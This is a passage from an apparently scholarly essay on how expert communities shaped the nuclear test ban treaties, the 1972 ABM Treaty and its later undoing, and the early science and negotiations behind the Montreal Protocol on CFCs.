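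With so few explosions to study, a competent seismologist could defend either formula. The Americans worried most about missing a secret test, and the Soviet delegation worried about losing the technical basis for a treaty. Each side may have asked for stronger proof of the conclusion it feared. Haas expects uncertainty to create an opening for experts, but here it also left room for national loyalties. The scientists shared a discipline but not tests of validity, and sharing those tests is one of the four things that define an epistemic community. Bethe's colleagues in Washington came much closer to being such a community than the two delegations in Geneva did.

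### From a full ban to a limited one

The diplomats continued without an agreed technical basis and came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had agreed on a ban that exempted small underground tests and a temporary moratorium on those tests, but not on the number of inspections or the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of agreement at that month's summit disappeared. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Together they exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

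Under President Kennedy the argument narrowed to the number of inspections. The United States usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was later willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would accept two or three. The gap was small, but it was no longer technical. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Calling the question technical had brought the two sides together, but it could not settle whether foreigners might travel around the Soviet Union.

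The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the American and Soviet governments a new reason to make progress on a test ban. In the summer of 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators gave up on a full ban, and on 5 August their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal. Kennedy treated the treaty as a bipartisan matter, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it after he accepted their conditions on testing and monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

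### Explaining the 1963 treaty

An explanation of the 1963 test ban has to account for its timing as well as its content. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected such limited agreements until the late spring of 1963.

Scientific advice helps to explain why the treaty banned tests in the air but not underground. The Geneva experts had found that monitors could detect explosions in the air from a distance but would struggle with small ones underground. Bethe's side got its first treaty, but the terms also matched what opponents of a full ban had wanted. In September 1958 Teller was already looking for a way to keep underground tests legal, and a few months later John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, urged a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the treaty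 might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground.

Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the air spread over long distances, was also a reason to ban atmospheric tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected eight. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one man died. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, took up the test ban, and protest grew in many countries. This pressure helps to explain the Senate's large majority, but it had been strong for years before 1963. Scientists had also helped to create it by publicly disputing official assurances that fallout was nearly harmless.

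Scientists from both blocs were meeting privately as well. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories called on scientists to confer about the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The annual Pugwash conferences that followed became an unofficial channel between East and West, where participants could try out ideas before governments took them up.

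Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash probably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They warn that its informal methods and still-secret records make its effect hard to judge. Pugwash was also not wholly independent of governments. In the early 1960s the US State Department forbade members of an official advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Pugwash may have contributed to the 1963 treaty, but the present evidence does not prove that it did.

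*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's alternative explanation of the treaty, which centers on Germany. In his account, Soviet leaders feared that a nuclear-armed West Germany would try to overturn the division of the country. They put pressure on West Berlin, an exposed Western outpost inside East Germany, partly to convey this fear. Kennedy understood the message but was unwilling to force the West German government to renounce nuclear weapons openly. A test ban was an indirect way to keep West Germany from acquiring them, because a country would find it much harder to build its first bomb without testing in the atmosphere.

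During the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union came to understand that West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also agreed to keep a large force in West Germany. Trachtenberg calls this a "web of understandings" underlying the treaty. On this account, the treaty came when it did because Khrushchev's failure in Cuba had persuaded him that he had nothing more to gain from confrontation.

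The argument has weak points. Historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted nuclear weapons, and unwritten understandings are hard to document. The treaty also allowed underground tests, so it did not fully block the development of weapons, and some of Kennedy's own advisers doubted that it would stop other countries. But the records that Burr and Montford published show Soviet anxiety about West Germany and Kennedy's hope of isolating China, which was close to its own bomb. State interest explains the treaty's date better than anything the scientists did, while their work and the fear of fallout explain more about which tests it banned.

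### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The dispute of 1959 transformed seismology. In the early 1960s the Pentagon increased its funding for the field more than thirtyfold to improve detection. By the late 1970s instruments could record higher frequencies, which make explosions easier to tell from earthquakes. In 1979 a Norwegian array used this method to pick out a Soviet test of half a kiloton, a tenth of the underground threshold the Geneva experts had set.

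Public pressure returned in the early 1980s. Reagan administration officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war provoked the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding, heavily qualified freeze resolution in 1983. Activists then concentrated on a test ban as a concrete step.

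Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, was the key figure in the Soviet Union. He travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the following March. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He later extended the halt through 1986, but Reagan did not join it.

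In October 1985 a conference in Copenhagen marked the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth and covered the "open world" he had urged on Roosevelt. There Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had chaired the Federation of American Scientists, that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The two had met through exchanges that began with a dispute over missile defence.

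Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was already planning something similar for both countries' test sites. He presented the plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and after a weekend of consultation Velikhov signed an agreement with the council's chairman. Members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, strongly opposed it, but by July American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. They and their Soviet colleagues began to set up three stations. The project also used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

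The Soviet Union was not testing that summer, so the stations recorded no Soviet nuclear explosions. But the stations showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments close to one of its most secret sites. Private scientists had obtained this access after diplomats had argued about inspection for decades.

The main accounts of this episode come from people who took part. Von Hippel, Cochran and the Soviet space scientist Roald Sagdeev wrote the 2026 history, and *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues 2025) is a tribute written after Velikhov's death. The participants know details that no outsider could, but they are poorly placed to judge how much their own work mattered. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), a standard history of the first negotiations, has a related gap. Its list of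 interviewees includes Eisenhower, Bethe, Fisk and Teller but names no Soviet participants.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista filled part of that gap in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, physicians and peace researchers. He worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, so he could look for the scientists' effect inside the Soviet government, where Western participants could not see it. According to a review by Abrams (2001), also titled *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista compared the scientists' influence with other explanations and concluded that Gorbachev's moratorium came at least partly from these outside groups, and not from new thinking in the foreign and defence ministries.

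This is the best evidence that scientists affected Soviet policy on testing, but it should be read with care. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues 2019), Evangelista singles out a 1972 archival report as particularly valuable. In it, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group tried to justify continued state support, so its author had reason to stress success. Evangelista also writes that newer research on Soviet scientists gives a much richer story than he could tell.

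### Congress stops American testing

On 8 August 1986 Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The House voted by 234 to 155 to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did not test. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran attribute much of this result to the Soviet display of openness. In *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, Cortright (2025) credits citizens' groups, which had collected more than a million signatures in three months and organised civil disobedience at the Nevada test site. Cortright led one of those groups at the time, so each account favours its author's own side. The two explanations are compatible, since a petition could make members want a ban and the seismic stations could ease their doubts about Soviet cheating.

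The Senate rejected the measure that year and again refused to follow the House in 1987 and 1988. By 1992 the Cold War was over. The Soviet test programme had also stopped, largely because of protest in Kazakhstan. After an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive material in February 1989, public anger forced the site to close. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990, and Russia did not test under the moratorium that followed.

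Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican senator, then sponsored a moratorium with two Democrats, James Exon and George Mitchell. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 26. The moratorium suspended testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 further tests for safety and reliability, and required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. The sponsors attached it to a spending bill with money for Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state, and he signed it reluctantly in October 1992. Six years had passed since the seismogram reached the House, and the collapse of the Soviet Union probably influenced more senators than the stations did.

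The law still allowed up to 15 tests, and in 1993 the weapons laboratories asked for all of them. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, had no background in nuclear weapons and asked to hear both sides before deciding. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes the meeting, where von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, argued that the proposed tests did not meet the law's conditions. Two more senior advisers supported testing for political reasons. One of them, the physicist Sidney Drell, thought the laboratory directors would not support a treaty without the tests.

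O'Leary decided that the tests were unnecessary. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed, but Clinton sided with her. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director had said in effect that the laboratories could accept a ban if they were paid as much for not testing as for testing. The administration guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, and the laboratories turned to computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. Outside experts won this argument against the government's own specialists, but they needed a sympathetic energy secretary, a president who already wanted a treaty, and a settlement that protected the laboratories' budgets.

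### The 1996 treaty

Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. The talks ended without the unanimity their rules required (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Clinton signed it two weeks later. The treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, and 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries monitor compliance.

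The US Senate's 1999 vote on ratifying the treaty split largely along party lines. Of the 54 Republican senators, 50 voted against it, and it failed to win a simple majority when it needed two-thirds. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch every violation and that American weapons would stay reliable without tests. After the vote, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the technical questions and concluded that the treaty's benefits far outweighed anything another country could gain from tiny secret tests. The Senate has still not approved the treaty.

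The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Other states have continued to ratify, and Tonga became the 179th to do so in July 2026, according to the treaty organisation's announcement, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (LiveNews.co.nz 2026). Only three countries have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017.

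In late 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing because other countries were doing so, although his energy secretary said the country was planning no nuclear explosions "at this time". The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, cites a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out experiments with a nuclear yield. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran reply that Washington has produced no evidence of Russian tests and that the seismic evidence for Chinese tests is ambiguous. Burr and Montford reported in 2003 that monitors could detect tests above one kiloton anywhere with high probability. The accusations therefore now concern much smaller explosions than those the experts argued over in 1959.

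## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its undoing

While the test ban talks centred on whether a country could hide a forbidden explosion, another group of American experts, many of them economists and political scientists, asked which weapons made nuclear war more likely. They concluded that defences against missiles were among the worst. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty is probably the best evidence that an expert community's theory became an agreement between the superpowers, but historians disagree about how much the theory influenced it.

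### Why defending cities could make war likelier

By the early 1960s each superpower was building missiles that could reach the other's cities in about half an hour. Neither could stop a large attack, so each tried to prevent one by threatening to strike back. That threat depends on how many missiles would survive a surprise attack. Strategists use the term strategic stability for a balance in which neither side could gain from striking first.

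In a hypothetical case, two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds 200 interceptors that can each stop one missile. If the undefended country attacks first, 800 missiles get through and the interceptors hardly matter. If the defended country attacks first and destroys 850 missiles on the ground, its opponent has only 150 left to fire back, and the interceptors could stop them all. A partial defence is therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is struck first.

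The undefended country's leaders can make the same calculation. In a crisis, they might fire early to avoid losing their missiles, and the defended country's leaders, expecting this, would have a reason to fire even earlier. Outside a crisis, the undefended country would build more missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made this argument about an arms race to Congress in June 1972, according to declassified records that the National Security Archive published in 2001.

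On this reasoning, both countries should protect their missiles, for example by putting them in submarines, and leave their cities exposed. Most senior American officers found the idea odd, according to a passage by Trachtenberg quoted in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler 1992). It seemed to mean that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles and should not defend its own people even if it could.

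Some scholars also doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, as Maurer (2018) reports in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Others think nuclear war would be so destructive that the exact balance hardly matters. The argument against city defences is strongest when interceptors can stop a weakened retaliation but are too few to stop a full attack, which was roughly what engineers could offer in the 1960s.

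### The strategists around 1960

Much of this thinking began at RAND. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, showed that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their bases. Because of his studies, RAND's main concern became whether the forces meant for retaliation would survive an attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND and Harvard, reasoned that if both sides were safer when both could retaliate, enemies could make useful agreements about weapons without trusting each other or settling their quarrels.

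The MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner came to a similar view after directing the staff of a 1957 government study of American defences, which convinced him that "it was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a nuclear war. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. The enlarged book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, which was unusual for such a specialised subject.

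### Adler's argument

Adler treats these people as a national epistemic community made up of factions. One faction thought clashing national interests caused wars. The other thought weapons themselves caused tension, and many of its members hoped for disarmament. The factions agreed on what to do in the short term and shared opponents, including strategists who thought the United States should prepare to fight and win a nuclear war. This is a looser group than Haas's definition describes, since its members did not share all their values. It fits Sebenius's picture of experts as a coalition.

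In Adler's account, officials then took up the community's ideas. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser, and in 1961 the government created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Eisenhower's science advisers had first recommended. McNamara, the defence secretary, came to see the arms race as a cycle in which each side reacted to the other. In January 1967 he took the current and former presidential science advisers to President Johnson, whom they told that a defence against a Soviet attack would not work.

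This was about as much access as experts can get, but it did not settle the question. Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he gave up missile defence while the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system that he said would protect the country against China.

Adler then traces how the ideas reached Moscow. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two American physicists presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. From 1965 a Soviet-American study group on disarmament met regularly for ten years. At first these contacts seemed to change little. When Johnson and McNamara argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet when formal talks on strategic arms opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet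 negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, expressed concern that missile defences were destabilising.

The Americans may not have caused the change in the Soviet position. In August 1970 the CIA noted that the Soviet Union had sharply cut its plans for defending Moscow, probably because Soviet planners realised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Soviet engineers could have learned this from their own tests. Adler lists other Soviet motives for an agreement: the American lead in technology, the wish to fix parity with the United States in a treaty, better relations with the West, and savings for the civilian economy. He shows that the ideas were available in Moscow and that Soviet officials later used them, but it remains uncertain whether those officials would have reached the same position without American help.

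The treaty closely matched the theory. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, and banned any defence of the national territory. It also banned testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air or in space. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States kept one in North Dakota, which Congress soon had shut down.

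### Cameron's account of Nixon's motives

Cameron argues that political trouble at home was the main cause of the 1972 agreements. Nixon did not believe in strategic stability when he took office. He wanted a missile defence, partly to bargain with, and in March 1969 his administration proposed Safeguard, a 12-site system mainly to protect missile silos. But the backlash against the Vietnam War was turning into a revolt against the whole military effort to contain communism, and Safeguard became one of its first targets. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote saved the system.

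The narrow margin changed thinking inside the administration. According to Maurer, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought that America's better electronics would eventually give it a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. Once they saw that Congress would not pay for 12 sites, they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to the few sites Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted strict limits because they accepted the theory of stability. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital, and the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. Nixon and Kissinger had probably expected a refusal, which they could have used to justify asking Congress for more sites.

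The talks then stalled over offensive missiles. By late 1970 Nixon had no success to show in Vietnam or with China and needed a breakthrough somewhere. The White House pressed ahead, and in May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with temporary limits on offensive weapons. The second agreement signed in Moscow, a five-year Interim Agreement, froze land-based missile launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and a little over 1,050 for the United States, and also capped launchers on submarines.

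Nixon told Congress that the agreements made both nations safer by limiting a wasteful arms race. In private he shared many of his critics' doubts and thought the public had lost its will. "The real question is whether the Americans give a damn anymore," he said a few weeks before the signing. Kissinger had gone further in May 1969, advising Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest". A ban would let the Soviet Union retaliate more heavily, which he feared could weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Believers in strategic stability would have seen that same effect as the ban's main benefit.

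Cameron's book *The Double Game* finds this gap between public language and private belief in three presidencies. According to Allison's (2019) review, the evidence includes White House recordings of Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon talking with their closest advisers. These recordings are much better evidence of what the presidents believed than the speeches and testimony in which they used the experts' terms.

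The Interim Agreement also did not limit MIRV, the technology the theory most needed it to cover. MIRV puts several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, and the United States was starting to deploy it. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. MIRV made sense as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the treaty had just limited those defences to a token number. The Nixon administration nonetheless planned on about 3,200 MIRV warheads by 1977, and it continued to develop a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Laird made such improvements a condition of his support. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because the negotiators counted launchers while the technology advanced rapidly.

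### What each account leaves out

| Question | Adler | Cameron |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the treaty limit defences? | The theory identified them as destabilising | Safeguard was vulnerable in Congress, and defences worried Moscow most |
| Why 1972? | Weak: the theory had existed for 12 years | The Vietnam backlash, the Soviet build-up and Nixon's need for a success |
| Why did warhead programmes continue? | Weak: the theory opposed them | They reassured allies, conservatives and the Pentagon |
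| Why did Soviet positions change? | Contacts with American experts | A wish for recognised parity and prestige |

Cameron has the better explanation of the timing and of MIRV. He explains less fully how opponents of the war came to target missile defence, out of the many weapons they could have chosen, and won half the Senate. Safeguard was expensive, but senators also attacked it as technically unworkable, an argument they had learned from scientists. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported the system, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed it.

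Public protest also mattered. In 1968 and 1969 residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes, and Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities. The scientists did not create the hostility to military spending, and they had not been able to stop Sentinel before 1969. They helped most when senators who already wanted to cut a weapon needed a respectable reason to cut missile defense.

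### Dissent and the end of the Science Advisory Committee

Some of the most effective critics had learned about missile defence as government advisers. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat the interceptors with decoys and other cheap countermeasures. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin describes the article as a public summary of their work on panels of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had created after Sputnik and which had advised him on the test ban. Nixon made it known that he relied on the Pentagon for technical judgements about Safeguard. During the 1969 hearings, former members of the committee and former science advisers opposed Safeguard. One senator said he could not find a single former presidential science adviser who wanted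 to deploy it.

A similar conflict arose over the supersonic transport, a proposed airliner that would fly faster than sound. In 1969 Garwin led a review of the project for Nixon that produced a highly critical report, which the White House kept secret. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote in a letter meant for Congressman Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, concludes that the letter was intended to deceive Reuss. Garwin testified against the aircraft in Congress, which ended the project's funding in 1971.

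The committee had planned to discuss how to improve its relations with the president at its meeting in the autumn of 1972. Guyford Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation, recalls in his memoir *In War and Peace* (2002) that he arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez leaving. "We've been fired," Alvarez said. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the White House Office of Science and Technology. Stever took over the adviser's work from outside the White House. Responsibility for military technology went to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, although officials later said that Stever could advise on defence too.

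Stever accepts that the public dissent was an immediate cause but calls it "simplistic" to blame the missile defence fight alone. The committee had been losing influence since 1961, when Kennedy's national security adviser enlarged his own staff and took over much of the work on which the science advisers had built their reputation. The advisers then took on subjects such as pollution and energy, where analysis rarely gave a clear answer. Johnson's staff lost confidence in them during the Vietnam War. Nixon's plan also abolished two other White House bodies, so it was partly a general reorganisation.

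Stever gained a post from the change, so he was not a neutral witness, but his memoir contains evidence that resentment mattered. When he asked for a replacement for the committee, Nixon's officials refused, and he recalls that its name was "anathema" to the White House. The more likely account is that dissent decided the committee's fate once it had become less useful to the president. Nixon abolished it more than three years after the Safeguard hearings, having waited until he won re-election.

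If the dissenters had stayed quiet, they might have kept their access to a president who was not taking their advice. By speaking out, they influenced the Senate but probably shortened the committee's life. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, but presidents never again gave a panel of physicists comparable influence over weapons.

### Arms control becomes a party question

The ABM Treaty began with wide support. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972. Some of its critics were Democrats, including Senator Henry Jackson, who thought Nixon had given away too much.

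The consensus weakened as the Soviet arsenal grew. American strategists had expected the Soviet Union to stop once it reached parity. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, thought the build-up could mean that Moscow wanted to catch up and stop, or that it wanted superiority and perhaps the ability to win a nuclear war. The theory of stability gave no way to tell which. In 1976 Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against further arms agreements on existing terms. Many of its members joined the Reagan administration. By the 1980s most defenders of the treaty were Democrats, and its strongest opponents were conservative Republicans.

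On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which opponents called Star Wars, was to study interceptors and lasers, some of them in space. Teller had encouraged the idea. Bethe and Garwin opposed it, as did the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicists Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They argued, as Bethe and Garwin had in 1968, that an attacker could add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Thousands of scientists pledged to refuse money from the programme. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that researchers would need at least another decade to learn whether beam weapons could work.

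Physicists who supported the initiative organised too, and three of them founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend it. The institute later disputed the findings of climate science. Each party could now find distinguished physicists who supported its position, and a president no longer faced a nearly united profession, as Nixon had in 1969.

The programme put pressure on the treaty's ban on space-based defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would allow testing of futuristic systems. Americans who had negotiated the treaty publicly disputed this reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that violated the traditional one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. By then the government had spent roughly $30 billion on the initiative without deploying a system. Technical difficulty and the end of the Cold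 War explain much of this, but the negotiators' testimony helped keep the treaty intact for the time being.

### American withdrawal

George W. Bush took office in 2001 intending to build a national defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea, Iraq and Iran. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, his administration dismissed the State Department's entire scientific panel on arms control, which Garwin chaired. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said openly that the planned tests would violate the treaty. On 13 December 2001 Bush gave Russia six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

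Bush withdrew under a clause that Pentagon officials had demanded 30 years earlier. Maurer explains that American supporters of stability and the Soviet delegation both thought a right of withdrawal was unnecessary. Laird's side insisted on one because it saw the treaty as a pause, after which the United States might deploy better technology. The compromise gave supporters of stability immediate limits and helped the treaty pass, but it also made the treaty easy to leave once a president no longer accepted the reasoning behind it.

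The theory predicted that new defences would bring a new arms race, and the record since 2002 is mixed. The United States built only 44 long-range interceptors, too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, and both countries went on reducing their deployed warheads for years. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several weapons designed to evade missile defences and named the American withdrawal as the reason, though he may have wanted such weapons anyway. Gallagher (2019), who supports arms control, argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the idea of strategic stability has become more of a hindrance than a help, because it treats security cooperation as a mainly technical way to steady deterrence.

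### The end of New START

The last treaty in this line, New START (2010), limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, with only Republicans opposed. President Obama had promised to modernise the American arsenal, much as Nixon's administration had paired limits with new weapons. President Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

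In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept a formal extension and called for a new, modernised treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty in force limited either country's long-range nuclear missiles or its defences against them. American officials want any successor to include China, which has a much smaller but fast-growing arsenal and has refused to join such talks. In January 2025 Trump had also ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, the kind of defence that the 1972 treaty prohibited.

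## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Experts on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, have the strongest claim to have changed world policy. In September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Three years later the treaty's members agreed to stop using them altogether. No army depended on CFCs, so the security fears that had defeated the atomic scientists hardly arose. Large companies did depend on them, and the main alternative explanations for the agreements concern those companies rather than the experts.

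### The chlorine reaction

CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing near the ground. These qualities made them useful but also keep them in the air for a very long time. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs with an instrument he had built and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. He assumed they were harmless. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to them.

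Their answer appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. The gases slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming another O₂ molecule and releasing the chlorine to repeat the cycle. Rowland and Molina estimated that one chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction stopped the cycle. Because CFCs last for decades or longer, chlorine would keep reaching the stratosphere long after production stopped.

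### Aerosol bans and stalled talks, 1975–1985

DuPont had the most to lose because it owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research to test the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

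In 1975 Oregon banned CFC spray cans, and Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, told the national press that it would stop making them. Other companies followed. In 1978 the US government banned nearly all CFC sprays, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These were the easiest cuts to make because replacing the propellant in a spray can was cheap.

The European Community did less than the United States. In 1980 it froze CFC production capacity and told its members to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level. Its factories had plenty of unused capacity, so the freeze barely limited production. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban. Foreign competitors gained, and DuPont concluded that it should never again face a rule that applied only to American companies.

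The scientific case then seemed to weaken. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer in the long run. By 1983, after chemists had revised their measurements of several reactions, its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed limits on all uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, did not act on the proposal. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

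International talks under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began in 1982. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Nordic countries, known as the Toronto Group, proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt a law that it already had itself, as one would expect if state or industry interests drove their positions. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its signatories to do research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs.

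### The Antarctic hole

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Scientists had expected a slow decline over many decades, and no model had predicted such a hole. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low readings, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

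Scientists had three explanations for the ozone loss. Some blamed chlorine, some thought changing winds had brought up ozone-poor air from below, and others pointed to the solar cycle. The chlorine reactions proposed in 1974 could not destroy so much ozone so quickly, but in 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an additional mechanism. Thin clouds form in the very cold air of the polar winter, and reactions on the surface of their particles release chlorine from the harmless compounds that normally hold it. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone.

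In August and September 1987 scientists flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole on American aircraft and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. They announced this two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. They also had no proof that ozone was thinning over the rest of the world. That proof came in March 1988, when a panel of more than 100 scientists reported losses of 1.7 to 3 per cent over northern middle latitudes since 1969.

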